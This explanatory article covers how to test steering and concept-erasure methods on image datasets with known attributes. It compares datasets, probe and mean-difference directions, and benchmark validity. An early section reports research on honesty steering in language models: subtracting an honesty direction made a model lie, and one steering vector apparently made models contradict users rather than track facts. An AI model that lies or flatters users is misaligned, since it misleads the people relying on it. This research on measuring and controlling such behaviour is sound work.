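# Testing steering and concept-editing methods on image datasets with known attributes

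## Steering, concept editing and the problem of knowing whether they worked

Steering and concept editing change what a neural network does by changing the numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher picks a concept, which is any property a person can name and label, such as eyeglasses in a photograph, a polite tone or honesty. The researcher then finds something inside the network that seems to correspond to the concept and strengthens, weakens or removes it. Steering makes the change while the model runs and leaves the trained weights alone. Concept editing is a looser term that also covers methods that make the change permanent. Researchers use both to control chatbots, stop image classifiers from relying on irrelevant cues, and find out which concepts a model depends on.

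Steering a model or editing one of its concepts is fairly easy, but it is harder to know whether the change had the intended effect. This is especially true when the model writes free text, because a person or another model then has to read and judge it. Instead of such open-ended tests, some researchers prefer known-attribute tests, in which they have a record of every relevant concept in the input and fix the correct output in advance. Images suit these tests well. For example, researchers can use portraits labelled for eyeglasses or photographs to which they have added a watermark.

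### Representations and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, written h. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. An image encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 compresses a photograph into one final vector, which a small classifier can then use to tell, for instance, one bird species from another. A language model instead splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer. In GPT-2-XL, an older model from OpenAI, each vector has 1,600 entries.

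Single entries in these lists rarely match anything a person would name, but directions through the space sometimes do. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea's popularity partly to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If that held generally, adding one fixed vector to the vector for any male word would give the vector for its female counterpart. A vector that researchers take to stand for a concept in this way is called a concept direction.

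Researchers commonly find a concept's direction in one of two ways. The first is to take the mean difference, which is the average representation of inputs with the concept minus the average of inputs without it. The second is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from representations, and use its weights as the direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used a linear probe in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and called the result a concept activation vector. For one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. But they also warned that the procedure produces a vector even from a random set of images.

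Directions take little compute to find and are easy to do arithmetic with, which largely explains why so many methods use them. That doesn't show that networks store concepts this way. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, has known counterexamples (some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle). The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support and is hard to refute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee and colleagues are stricter, arguing that such a claim means little until its author names the model, the layer, the exact definition of the concept and the dataset. Scores can vary widely between datasets. One set of word vectors reportedly solved 75%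 of "a is to b as c is to what?" puzzles on one test but solved under 30% on a larger one.

### Three ways to change a representation

The simplest intervention adds the concept direction v to the representation:

h′ = h + αv

The researcher sets the strength α, and a negative α pushes the other way. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built directions from as few as two prompts, for example by subtracting the representation of "Hate" from that of "Love". Adding a direction for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. The strength needs tuning because a weak push does nothing and a very strong one garbles the text. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) choose the strength on one half of their test instructions and score it on the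 other.

Projection removes a concept by deleting whatever part of h lies along its direction. For a v of length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

where v·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far h extends along v.

Suppose an encoder produced two numbers per photograph. Portraits with eyeglasses average (4, 5) and portraits without them average (1, 1). The mean difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). A new portrait has h = (2, 1), so its reading along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The table shows how addition with α = 3 and projection each change this portrait. The last column gives the reading for a second concept, hats, whose direction we assume is (1, 0).

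| | Representation | Eyeglasses reading | Hat reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| After adding 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 3.8 |
| After projecting out v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |

Both operations changed the eyeglasses reading as intended, but they also changed the hat reading, because the two directions are not perpendicular. A real encoder has hundreds of dimensions and much more room to keep concepts apart, but Kim and colleagues note that related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often give directions far from perpendicular. Projection also shifts portraits that have no eyeglasses to remove. The average portrait without eyeglasses, at (1, 1), has a reading of 1.4 along v, so projection moves it to (0.16, −0.12).

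The third intervention is more general. An affine map multiplies the representation by a matrix P and adds a fixed vector b:

h′ = Ph + b

Projection is the special case in which P deletes one direction and b is zero. Concept erasure chooses P and b so that no linear classifier can detect the concept better than a constant guess. This holds exactly when inputs with and without the concept have the same average representation after the change. Many maps achieve this, and the eraser in *LEACE* (2023) is the one that moves the representations least on average. Projecting out the mean difference also achieves it (in the example, both group averages become (0.16, −0.12)), but usually changes the representations more than necessary. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods coincide when the representations average to zero and have equal, uncorrelated spread in all directions. Real representations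 may not meet these conditions. Erasure is also guaranteed only against linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one may still detect the concept.

### What a validator wants to know

Someone who receives a steered or edited model, and has to decide whether to rely on it, has four questions:

1. Did the method find the right concept, or something that merely tends to occur with it?
2. Did the concept's effect on the output disappear (or appear, if the aim was to add it)?
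3. Did anything else change?
4. Does the result hold on new data?

Steering for honesty shows how awkward it is to check whether steering worked in free text. The usual method, described in the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), is to instruct a model to be honest on some prompts and to lie on others, then subtract the representations of one set from those of the other. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), adding the resulting direction made a model more honest, and subtracting it made the model lie where it had previously told the truth. This is decent evidence that the direction has something to do with honesty, but it doesn't establish what else the direction might represent.

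In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction meant to keep a model faithful to the facts instead of flattering the user. They used 64 facts, each in two versions, one in which the user asserts the wrong answer and one in which the user asserts the right one. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score in all four cases, but when the user was right, it lowered the score in three of them. This would be expected if the direction made the models contradict the user rather than stick to the facts. Testing only the cases where the user is wrong, which is the natural test to run, would have made the steering look successful.

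The model's answers then have to be judged. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tell a model that it made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and have the affected user ask about it. They write down in advance what an honest reply must disclose, which helps a lot, but a second language model still has to rate each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, and such judges make mistakes. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), a judge that sees a reply in isolation fails to detect subtle dishonesty. Luo and colleagues checked their automatic judge against three human raters. It scored 0.56 on a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, below the 0.80 they had required. The humans agreed almost perfectly, so the problem seems to lie more with the judge than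 with vagueness in the task.

Side effects are harder to check, because no one can list in advance everything that should stay the same. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) adds 40 control questions, on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, that honesty steering should not affect. This is a sensible check, but 40 questions cover only a small part of what might change. Herbster and colleagues found that adding the same honesty vector to every token lowered a model's results on three general benchmarks. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), the method of Turner and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by 13%, but informativeness on its own fell, and a model can appear more truthful partly by saying less.

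Steering has had mixed results on new data. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering effects that vary between inputs, sometimes vanish or reverse, and carry over poorly when the prompt changes. Luo and colleagues found that the gain in accuracy did not carry over to a new set of factual claims in any of three models. Herbster and colleagues got better results by combining their honesty direction with a method that corrects only the tokens that look dishonest, which raised a model's score on a separate honesty benchmark from 54% to 81%. In a social deduction game, steering the secret impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95%. Win rates have the advantage that they can be measured without a judge, but this one would also have risen if steering had simply made the impostors worse at the game.

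### The case for images, and the main doubt

With a watermark direction in place of the honesty direction, all four questions can be answered by counting, and nobody has to grade prose. The tester pastes a watermark into a copy of a cat photograph to make a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in whether one concept is present. For the first question, the tester checks whether the direction ranks marked copies above their clean originals. For the second, the tester removes the direction from a marked copy and checks whether the classifier now gives the same answer as it does for the original. Accuracy on photographs that never had a watermark measures one important kind of side effect, often called collateral damage, and images not used to find the direction serve as new data. The intervention is also simpler. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWORDBENCH* that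 the tester doesn't have to guess which token or layer to edit, because an encoder produces a single final vector.

If a method cannot remove a watermark from one vector, even with exact pairs to learn from and a correct answer to aim for, that is a reason to be wary of using it on honesty, where it would have neither. Success with watermarks is much weaker evidence that the method would work on honesty.

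The main doubt is that the labels describe the images rather than the model. A tester knows from the label that a photograph contains eyeglasses, but even careful labelling can't show whether the encoder registers them, whether it does so along one direction or several, or whether the classifier uses them.

Kim and colleagues ran an experiment showing that knowing a dataset's attributes isn't enough to predict which ones a network will rely on. They built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions in which the captions were reliable to different degrees. In the cleanest version the caption always matched the picture, so a network could have classified cabs perfectly by reading the word "cab". To see what the networks relied on, the researchers tested them on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks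 relied mainly on the image, however reliable the captions had been in training. For cucumbers, some relied on the caption.

A related problem arises when labels are accurate but don't match the distinction the model encodes. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small language model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello, where the position is known at every move. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The black and white labels were correct, but the model didn't encode that distinction linearly. Even a probe that works well may not give a usable direction for steering. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier can separate a concept cleanly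 even when there is no consistent direction along which to manipulate it.

How damaging this is for image tests depends on what the tester does next. Kim and colleagues got past it by deleting the captions and measuring the networks' accuracy, a test of the model that the controlled dataset made possible. Counterfactual pairs also provide information about the model, because the difference between the two representations in a pair shows how far, and in which direction, the watermark moved this encoder's vector for this photograph. The tester still has to find out whether those movements agree from one photograph to the next and whether the classifier reacts to them.

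## Choosing and checking an image dataset

How an image's attributes were determined affects what a tester can learn from it. A person may have labelled the attributes in a finished photograph. Someone may have edited a photograph, either by pasting in an object cut from another photograph or by adding a mark to a copy and keeping the original. Or a program may have rendered the scene from recorded settings. Labelled photographs give the least control over the image and rendered scenes give the most, but realism mostly falls as control increases.

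| What the tester knows | Examples | What the tester can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on finished photographs | CelebA, ISIC | Whether a direction detects the concept in new, natural images; accuracy lost on images without the concept | Whether removal restored the right answer, since no copy without the concept exists |
| Object and background, combined on purpose | Waterbirds | Whether accuracy still depends on the background after an edit | What the edit should have done to any single image |
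| An original and its altered copy | ImageNet-W, ImageNet-C | Whether removal brings back the answer for the original | Whether the method also works on concepts that occur naturally |
| Every setting of a drawn scene | FunnyBirds, CLEVR, dSprites, 3D Shapes | The right concept, its removal, side effects and new data, all inside the drawn world | Whether any of it holds for photographs |

### Labelled photographs

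CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled for 40 attributes, including eyeglasses, bangs and smiling. It doesn't come with a task, so testers have to choose one. Zaigrajew and colleagues have a classifier predict the attribute "male" and treat the other 39 as concepts to find and remove. Researchers also use CelebA to study spurious correlations, which are links between a label and an irrelevant attribute that hold in the training data but not in general. In that research, the classifier usually predicts blond hair, and "male" is the irrelevant attribute.

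CelebA's main advantage is its size. Only 6.5% of the training faces wear eyeglasses, but that is still 10,521 faces. However, many of the attributes are correlated. Of the training faces with a moustache, 99.96% also have the label "male", as do 79% of those with eyeglasses, compared with 42% of all training faces. The mean difference between faces with and without moustaches therefore probably includes much of what separates men from women in the encoder. If removing it disrupts a classifier for "male", you can't tell from the labels whether the method was imprecise or the data left no better direction to find. Some overlaps are less serious than they look because one of the labels is common. For example, 99.9% of faces with lipstick have the label "no beard", but so do 83% of all training faces.

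Several of the 40 attributes are also matters of opinion, such as whether a face is "attractive" or a nose is "pointy". A low detection score on these may reflect the annotators' taste as much as the method.

ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, is closer to a setting where mistakes matter. Other researchers labelled it by hand for eight artefacts, such as rulers and dark corners, and arranged the images so that the artefacts would mislead a classifier. Rulers appear beside 81% of malignant lesions and 31% of benign ones in the training images, but beside 8% of malignant lesions and 86% of benign ones in the test images, so a classifier that learned to associate rulers with malignancy will do badly. The dataset is small (1,822 training images), and Zaigrajew and colleagues had enough examples for only four of the eight artefacts. They also found that the validation images were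 a subset of the training images, so they had to evaluate their directions on the test images.

Counteranimal sorts photographs of 45 kinds of animal by whether the background is typical, such as a polar bear on snow, or unusual, such as a polar bear on grass. Zaigrajew and colleagues train on the typical photographs and test on the others. Each animal in their training set has only one type of background, so a direction for "snow" comes from comparing animals photographed in snow with different animals on other backgrounds. They also merged the labels "snow" and "white background", which is presumably why 55 centipedes in the training set are labelled as being in snow.

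### Waterbirds and its backgrounds

Waterbirds consists of bird photographs from an older collection, CUB, with the backgrounds replaced by scenes of land or water. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, the background nearly always matches the bird, while in the validation and test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
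|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but half of the test images. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of label and background.

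The three totals add up to 11,788, the number of photographs in CUB, so each bird seems to appear once, on one background. Waterbirds as distributed therefore contains no counterfactual pairs, although anyone with the scripts that made it could paste the same bird onto both backgrounds.

The lopsided training set creates a trap for anyone who wants a background direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that a water background always shifts the representation by a vector g and that a waterbird always shifts it by a vector b. Waterbirds make up 85.2% of the training images with water (1,057 of 1,241) and 1.6% of those with land (56 of 3,554). The average image with water minus the average image with land is then

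g + (0.852 − 0.016)b ≈ g + 0.84b

The supposed background direction also contains most of the bird direction. Zaigrajew and colleagues found this problem in preliminary experiments, where directions from randomly sampled images followed the bird. They therefore compare backgrounds within one kind of bird, so that b cancels. For "land" they compare landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and for "water" they compare waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land. This leaves them with less data. The rare side of the "water" comparison has 56 photographs, where they would normally use 500.

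They still call Waterbirds low-quality and keep its results in an appendix, because the directions for land and water are nearly opposite. With CLIP, the cosine similarity of the two mean differences is −0.76, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. This is a reasonable objection for their benchmark, which measures whether removing one concept disturbs another, since in Waterbirds the other concept is little more than the absence of the first. But it isn't evidence that the labels are wrong. For a tester who only wants to remove the background cue, the result is even mildly encouraging, because the two directions come from different birds and yet represent a change of background in largely the same way.

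Labels can also be wrong, and anyone who uses CUB's attributes as concepts should expect many doubtful ones. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with 312 attribute labels, such as the colour of the legs or the pattern on the belly. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels of single photographs with the majority label for the species. Across 17 attributes, when the species had the attribute, only 57.5% of the photographs were labelled as having it. Some of the mismatched labels may be correct, since a bird's belly can be hidden from the camera, so the figure isn't an error rate. The figure also doesn't apply to Waterbirds, which uses only the species labels to sort the birds into two broad groups, so confusing one sparrow with another would do no harm there.

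Zaigrajew and colleagues had also planned to use the cats and dogs in MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs by an object and what appears with it, such as cats with a sink or dogs with a bike. They rejected it after a few hours of looking through the images, having found dogs labelled as cats and pictures that contained neither the animal nor the object in the label. They give examples rather than an error rate, and they looked only at cats and dogs, but the errors were reason enough to reject the dataset because a test on known attributes needs correct labels.

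### Pairs that differ in one respect

ImageNet-W and ImageNet-C start from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. ImageNet-W lays a transparent word over the photograph. ImageNet-C applies one of 19 corruptions, such as glass blur or shot noise (a kind of graininess), at five levels of severity. Because software makes the altered copy, everything else in the photograph stays the same, including things nobody thought to label. Pasting a timestamp into the corner of a picture works the same way.

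Even with pairs, there may be no effect to remove. Zaigrajew and colleagues wrote "husky" across photographs of cats and "church" across photographs of goldfish, then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier lost.

| Encoder | "Husky" on cats | "Church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42 | 24 |
| SigLIP | 16 | 12 |
| DINOv2 | 0 | 0 |

CLIP and SigLIP learned from images together with text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone, and the researchers suspect that it never learned to attend to written words. A watermark test on DINOv2 would be worthless because the watermark doesn't change the model's answers, so a removal method that did nothing would appear to restore all of them.

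The watermark results have two further limitations. First, the researchers trained their classifiers on photographs with the name of the correct class written on them, to make the classifiers more sensitive to watermarks. They therefore partly created the weakness themselves, which makes it easier to measure but less like one that develops unnoticed in training. Second, the test set is small, with 500 photographs split evenly among ten classes. A loss of 12 points on goldfish amounts to only six photographs, so a difference of one photograph considerably changes how successful a removal method appears.

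Corruptions such as heavy noise can destroy details that the encoder needs. Watermarks mostly avoid this because the transparent word leaves the object visible. Editing the representation can't bring back information that never reached it, so when a method fails to restore accuracy on a noisy photograph, the task may have been impossible. Zaigrajew and colleagues leave out the highest severity, at which the object is often unrecognisable, but lower severities may well destroy necessary details too.

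### Scenes drawn from recorded settings

A program that renders its own images can make a counterfactual pair for any setting it controls. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,000 training and 500 test images of cartoon-like birds. Each bird has a beak (4 versions), wings (6), feet (4), eyes (3) and a tail (9), which gives 2,592 possible birds. The dataset uses 50 of these, chosen at random, as its species. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary from image to image. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly, so the task is solvable.

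Removing a bird's beak from an ordinary photograph, for example by painting over it, produces an image unlike any in the network's training set. If the network's output then changes, the cause may be the strange patch rather than the missing beak. Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training set, so that a bird without a beak is a normal input. When the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to treat those species as equally likely.

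The design also reduces the main doubt about known-attribute tests, which is that the labels describe the image and not the model. Since the researchers know every species, they can work out which sets of parts are enough to identify a bird. A network that classifies nearly all birds correctly must be using at least one of those sets. To find out which parts matter most, they delete each part in turn and measure the change in the output. They call the result "ground truth", but it relies on the simplifying assumption that the network handles each part separately. If a network responds only to a particular beak together with a particular tail, deleting one part at a time gives a misleading measure of how much each matters.

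Older drawn datasets are simpler still. dSprites contains 737,280 images of a flat white shape that varies in form, size, rotation and position, and 3D Shapes contains 480,000 images of a coloured object in a coloured room. Both include every combination of their settings, so for any image, the dataset already contains a version that differs in only one setting. CLEVR images show several simple solids, with a record of each one's shape, colour, size, material and position. CLEVR was designed to test visual reasoning, but the same records would also work for testing concept removal.

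Results from such pictures may not hold for photographs, and the question is open for each new use. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic versions of FunnyBirds, with real backgrounds and textured parts, and found that their analysis hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is somewhat reassuring for networks trained on FunnyBirds, but less so for an encoder such as CLIP, which learned its concepts from photographs and may represent a cartoon beak quite differently from a real one.

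### Pictures from image generators

Image generators could give researchers the control they have with drawn scenes in images that look like photographs, but it is hard to make those images match their labels. For example, a generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, because the blue jays in its training data have blue crowns.

Bader and colleagues built SUB, a set of 38,400 generated bird pictures, to avoid this problem. Their generator makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They run it twice from the same noise, once with a request for a blue jay with a yellow crown and once for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they average the two runs wherever they are similar. They gradually reduce the averaging until the two pictures develop independently, then discard the second. The remaining picture shows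 a blue jay with the yellow crown carried over from the second run.

Most of the work went into discarding pictures:

1. They kept 33 of CUB's 200 species, those for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 trial pictures.
2. They kept 45 attributes that a model for answering questions about images could identify in CUB with at least 90% accuracy.
3. They generated 500 pictures for each of the 1,485 combinations of species and attribute. The question-answering model rejected pictures that lacked the attribute, and they kept the 50 it was most confident about. Combinations with fewer than 50 acceptable pictures dropped out, which left 831.
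4. People judged 40 random pictures for each attribute, checking both the attribute and whether the bird was otherwise still itself. The researchers removed unreliable attributes and combinations, ending with 32 attributes and 768 combinations of 50 pictures each.

Human judges rated 98.9% of the attribute labels they checked as correct. The researchers acknowledge that people did not check every picture, but the labels look far cleaner than CUB's. The filtering favours species that a classifier identifies easily and attributes that a model detects easily, so SUB probably makes concepts look easier to detect than they are in natural images. SUB also lacks an unedited version of each picture, but it includes combinations of species and attributes that don't occur in nature, which break the link between a species and its usual colours.

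The encoders did poorly even with correct labels and a favourable selection. Bader and colleagues tested which of several written attributes CLIP and SigLIP models matched to each picture. The models chose the substituted attribute 39–46% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 9% for guessing, and they often chose the attribute that the species normally has. A linear probe might do better, because it reads a concept from the representation instead of matching pictures to text. Still, if a tester finds no good direction for "yellow crown", the encoder may barely represent it.

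Using generated pictures to find a direction is riskier than using them to test one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,860 real images of 41 concepts, such as "striped", "leather" and "grass". They also had three image generators make 200 pictures of each concept from fixed prompts. They computed each concept's direction in four image classifiers, once from the real pictures and once from the generated ones. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. By concept, it ranged from 0.70–0.82 for "guitarist" to 0.16–0.31 for "cast iron".

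Astolfi and colleagues also used an image generator to erase a concept from photographs of a related class, such as the grass around golf balls, and measured how much the concept's importance to the classifier's answer fell. Importance fell by 0.031 on average with directions from real images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with directions from generated images. They used the same edited photographs for both, so the difference comes from the directions. The individual values are widely scattered and most are near zero, so the averages are a poor guide to any one concept. The directions from real images do appear to track something the classifier uses, because the classifier's confidence in the class tended to fall more when the concept's importance fell more (a rank correlation of 0.66).

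A likely cause is that the generated pictures are too alike. When the researchers computed a direction from each of two separate batches of pictures of the same concept, the two directions agreed more closely for generated pictures than for real ones. The closer agreement seems to come from the generator repeating the same narrow version of the concept, not from better directions. Better prompts or the kind of filtering behind SUB might narrow the gap, but until someone shows that, it is safer to find directions on real images and use generated ones only for combinations that are rare in photographs.

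### Whether a benchmark separates good methods from bad

A dataset with flawless labels can still be a poor test. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published results for 22 training methods, most of them designed to stop classifiers from relying on spurious correlations. The best on Waterbirds was DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network. On NICO++, a collection of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water and dim light, the same method came second to last. Across all methods, doing well on one of these datasets went with doing slightly badly on the other. Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. (In Bell and colleagues' own runs a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds, so even the ranking on a single dataset isn't very stable.)

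They propose three tests that a benchmark should pass:

- Ordinary training must fail on it. If a network trained simply to minimise its average error does equally well on all groups, there is no problem to fix. They measure the spread of accuracy across groups.
- Methods must get different scores. They measure the spread of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- It must agree with similar benchmarks, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

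To apply the last test they need to say what makes two benchmarks similar. Counting how often the label and the irrelevant attribute occur together isn't enough. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, the counts would be the same but no classifier could exploit them. Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice. One copy, M_ERM, gets ordinary training. The other, M_RW, gets training in which each image counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In Waterbirds a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land (3,498 divided by 56), so relying on the background no longer pays. They compare how much probability the two copies give to the correct labels Y of the images X in the worst test group:

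K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

A K near zero means that discouraging the shortcut made no difference, while a high K means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. As expected, strengthening the correlation or blurring the birds with noise raised K, and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. Replacing the reweighted copy with one trained by another method gave almost the same values.

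| Dataset | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other datasets falls as the difference in K grows, so higher is better. Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests. ImageNetBG, which was built to study how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, fails all three. Bell and colleagues used a version without background labels, so the methods had only the class labels. The result therefore applies to that version more than to the photographs.

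MultiNLI is a language dataset. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious cue is the presence of words such as "not". MultiNLI passes the first two tests and fails the third, but that failure is less certain than it looks because the third test compares MultiNLI with the image datasets. Bell and colleagues compute K with one network for images and another for text, and warn that the two sets of values aren't comparable.

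K also depends on accurate attribute labels. When Bell and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, K was less effective at detecting the correlation. The low K of 0.18 that they report for the cats and dogs in MetaShift could therefore be partly due to the mislabelled pictures that Zaigrajew and colleagues found there.

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new problem compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. On five of the eight datasets they tried, this did at least as well as picking the method with the highest average, whether over all benchmarks or only the valid ones. The gains were often small. On Dollar Street, which shows household objects from around the world, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.65% to 59.25%. On MetaShift, following the advice lowered accuracy by more than three points.

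These results come from methods that change how a network is trained, so the rankings can't be assumed to carry over to steering, but the same tests can be used. One test checks whether ordinary training fails on a dataset, which doesn't depend on the method applied later. The other two would work with steering methods in place of training methods. There is already reason to expect rankings to disagree, because in the later benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the methods that were best at removing watermarks were not the best at removing noise.

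Bell and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, even though it passes their tests. The usual task links hair colour to a binary gender that annotators assigned by looking at the face, which they say reinforces views of gender that could harm people who are non-binary or don't conform to gender norms. The objection is at least as strong when the task is to predict "male", as in the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues. A tester who gives up CelebA for this reason loses a large set of overlapping natural attributes that Waterbirds doesn't replace. SUB, which has 32 attributes and no people, fills part of the gap.

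### A procedure for choosing

A dataset may contain cues that go along with the concept but that nobody thought to label. Choi and Lim (2025) search for such cues automatically in *ConceptScope*. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many, on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs. For each class, they set aside the features CLIP needs to recognise it, then flag the remaining features that are unusually strong. Among ImageNet's leatherback turtles, for example, about 75% are on beaches and only 15% underwater.

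Choi and Lim checked the tool against known biases. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all of the top ten images it retrieved for a suspected bias contained that bias, and on NICO++ 73–74% did. But the tool can find only what CLIP represents, so a tester who uses it to vet a dataset for experiments on CLIP may miss the same things CLIP misses.

A tester choosing a dataset could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which question matters most. To check removal, use exact pairs or drawn scenes. To check side effects and new data under natural conditions, add labelled photographs.
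2. Confirm that the model reacts to the concept. If accuracy is the same with and without it, choose another concept or another model.
3. Count the images in every combination of label and concept. Compare images with and without the concept inside each label, and treat a direction that rests on a few dozen images as provisional.
4. Look at a random sample from each combination for wrong labels, and check that no image appears in both the training and the test set.
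5. Search for unlabelled cues that accompany the concept, with a tool such as ConceptScope or by eye.
6. If the real problem comes with attribute labels, compute its K and prefer a benchmark with a similar value, using the same network for both.
7. Consider whether the categories are acceptable as well as accurate, especially if the pictures show people.

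## Testing whether a method finds the right direction

Counterfactual pairs give a tester something to compare a concept direction with. Take a photograph of a skin lesion, xᵢ⁻, and a copy with a timestamp added, xᵢ⁺. The difference between their representations is

rᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)

This reference direction shows how the timestamp moved the network's representation of that photograph. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) score a method by its alignment, which is the cosine similarity between its direction and each rᵢ, averaged over all pairs. A score of 1 means the method's direction matches every reference exactly.

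Treating these differences as the truth assumes that only the concept changed within each pair. This holds for pasted text but less well for FunnyBirds, where Pahde and colleagues "remove" a beak by swapping in a different one, so each difference mixes the loss of one beak with the addition of another. The score also assumes that an inserted mark affects the network as a naturally occurring one would, which can't be tested with pairs made by insertion.

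The average is also a fair measure of the method only if the concept moves every image in roughly the same direction. Suppose it moves half the images along (1, 1) and the other half along (1, −1). The best single direction is (1, 0), and its average cosine is 0.71. So a low score may mean that the method is poor, or that the concept has no single direction to find. To tell these apart, the tester can scale every rᵢ to length 1 and average them. The length of that average is the highest score any direction could get.

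### Why a good detector can point the wrong way

Without pairs, testers usually check how well a direction detects the concept. The standard measure is AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher along the direction than a random image without it (guessing gives 0.5). A high AUC is good evidence that the direction is related to the concept, but much weaker evidence that it is the direction in which the concept moves representations.

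To see why, suppose that the concept shifts the average representation by δ, the mean difference. Around each average, representations also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. The covariance matrix Σ describes this noise. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and its other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. Along a direction w, the two groups lie w·δ apart on average, and the noise has variance wᵀΣw. The direction that separates the groups best therefore maximises

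(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ δ, so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

With enough data and normally distributed noise, a linear probe trained by logistic regression converges to this direction, which generally differs from δ unless the noise has equal, uncorrelated spread in all directions.

A case with two numbers shows how far apart they can be. Let the concept add 1 to the first number and leave the second alone, so δ = (1, 0), and let the noise push the two numbers in opposite directions:

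Σ = [[0.6, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.6]]

The inverse of this matrix is [[0.6, 0.5], [0.5, 0.6]] divided by 0.11, so the probe direction is proportional to (0.6, 0.5). The second number has nearly as much weight as the first, although the concept never changes it. It helps the probe because noise that pushes the first number up usually pushes the second down, so adding the two cancels much of the error.

| Direction | Cosine with δ | AUC | Concept's shift left after projection | Best linear AUC after projection |
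|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.82 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Probe, (0.6, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.95 | 64% | 0.67 |

Projecting out the mean difference removes the whole shift. Projecting out the probe direction leaves a shift of (0.41, −0.49), which is 64% as long as the original, and a new linear classifier can still detect the concept better than chance. A tester who chose by AUC would still pick the probe direction.

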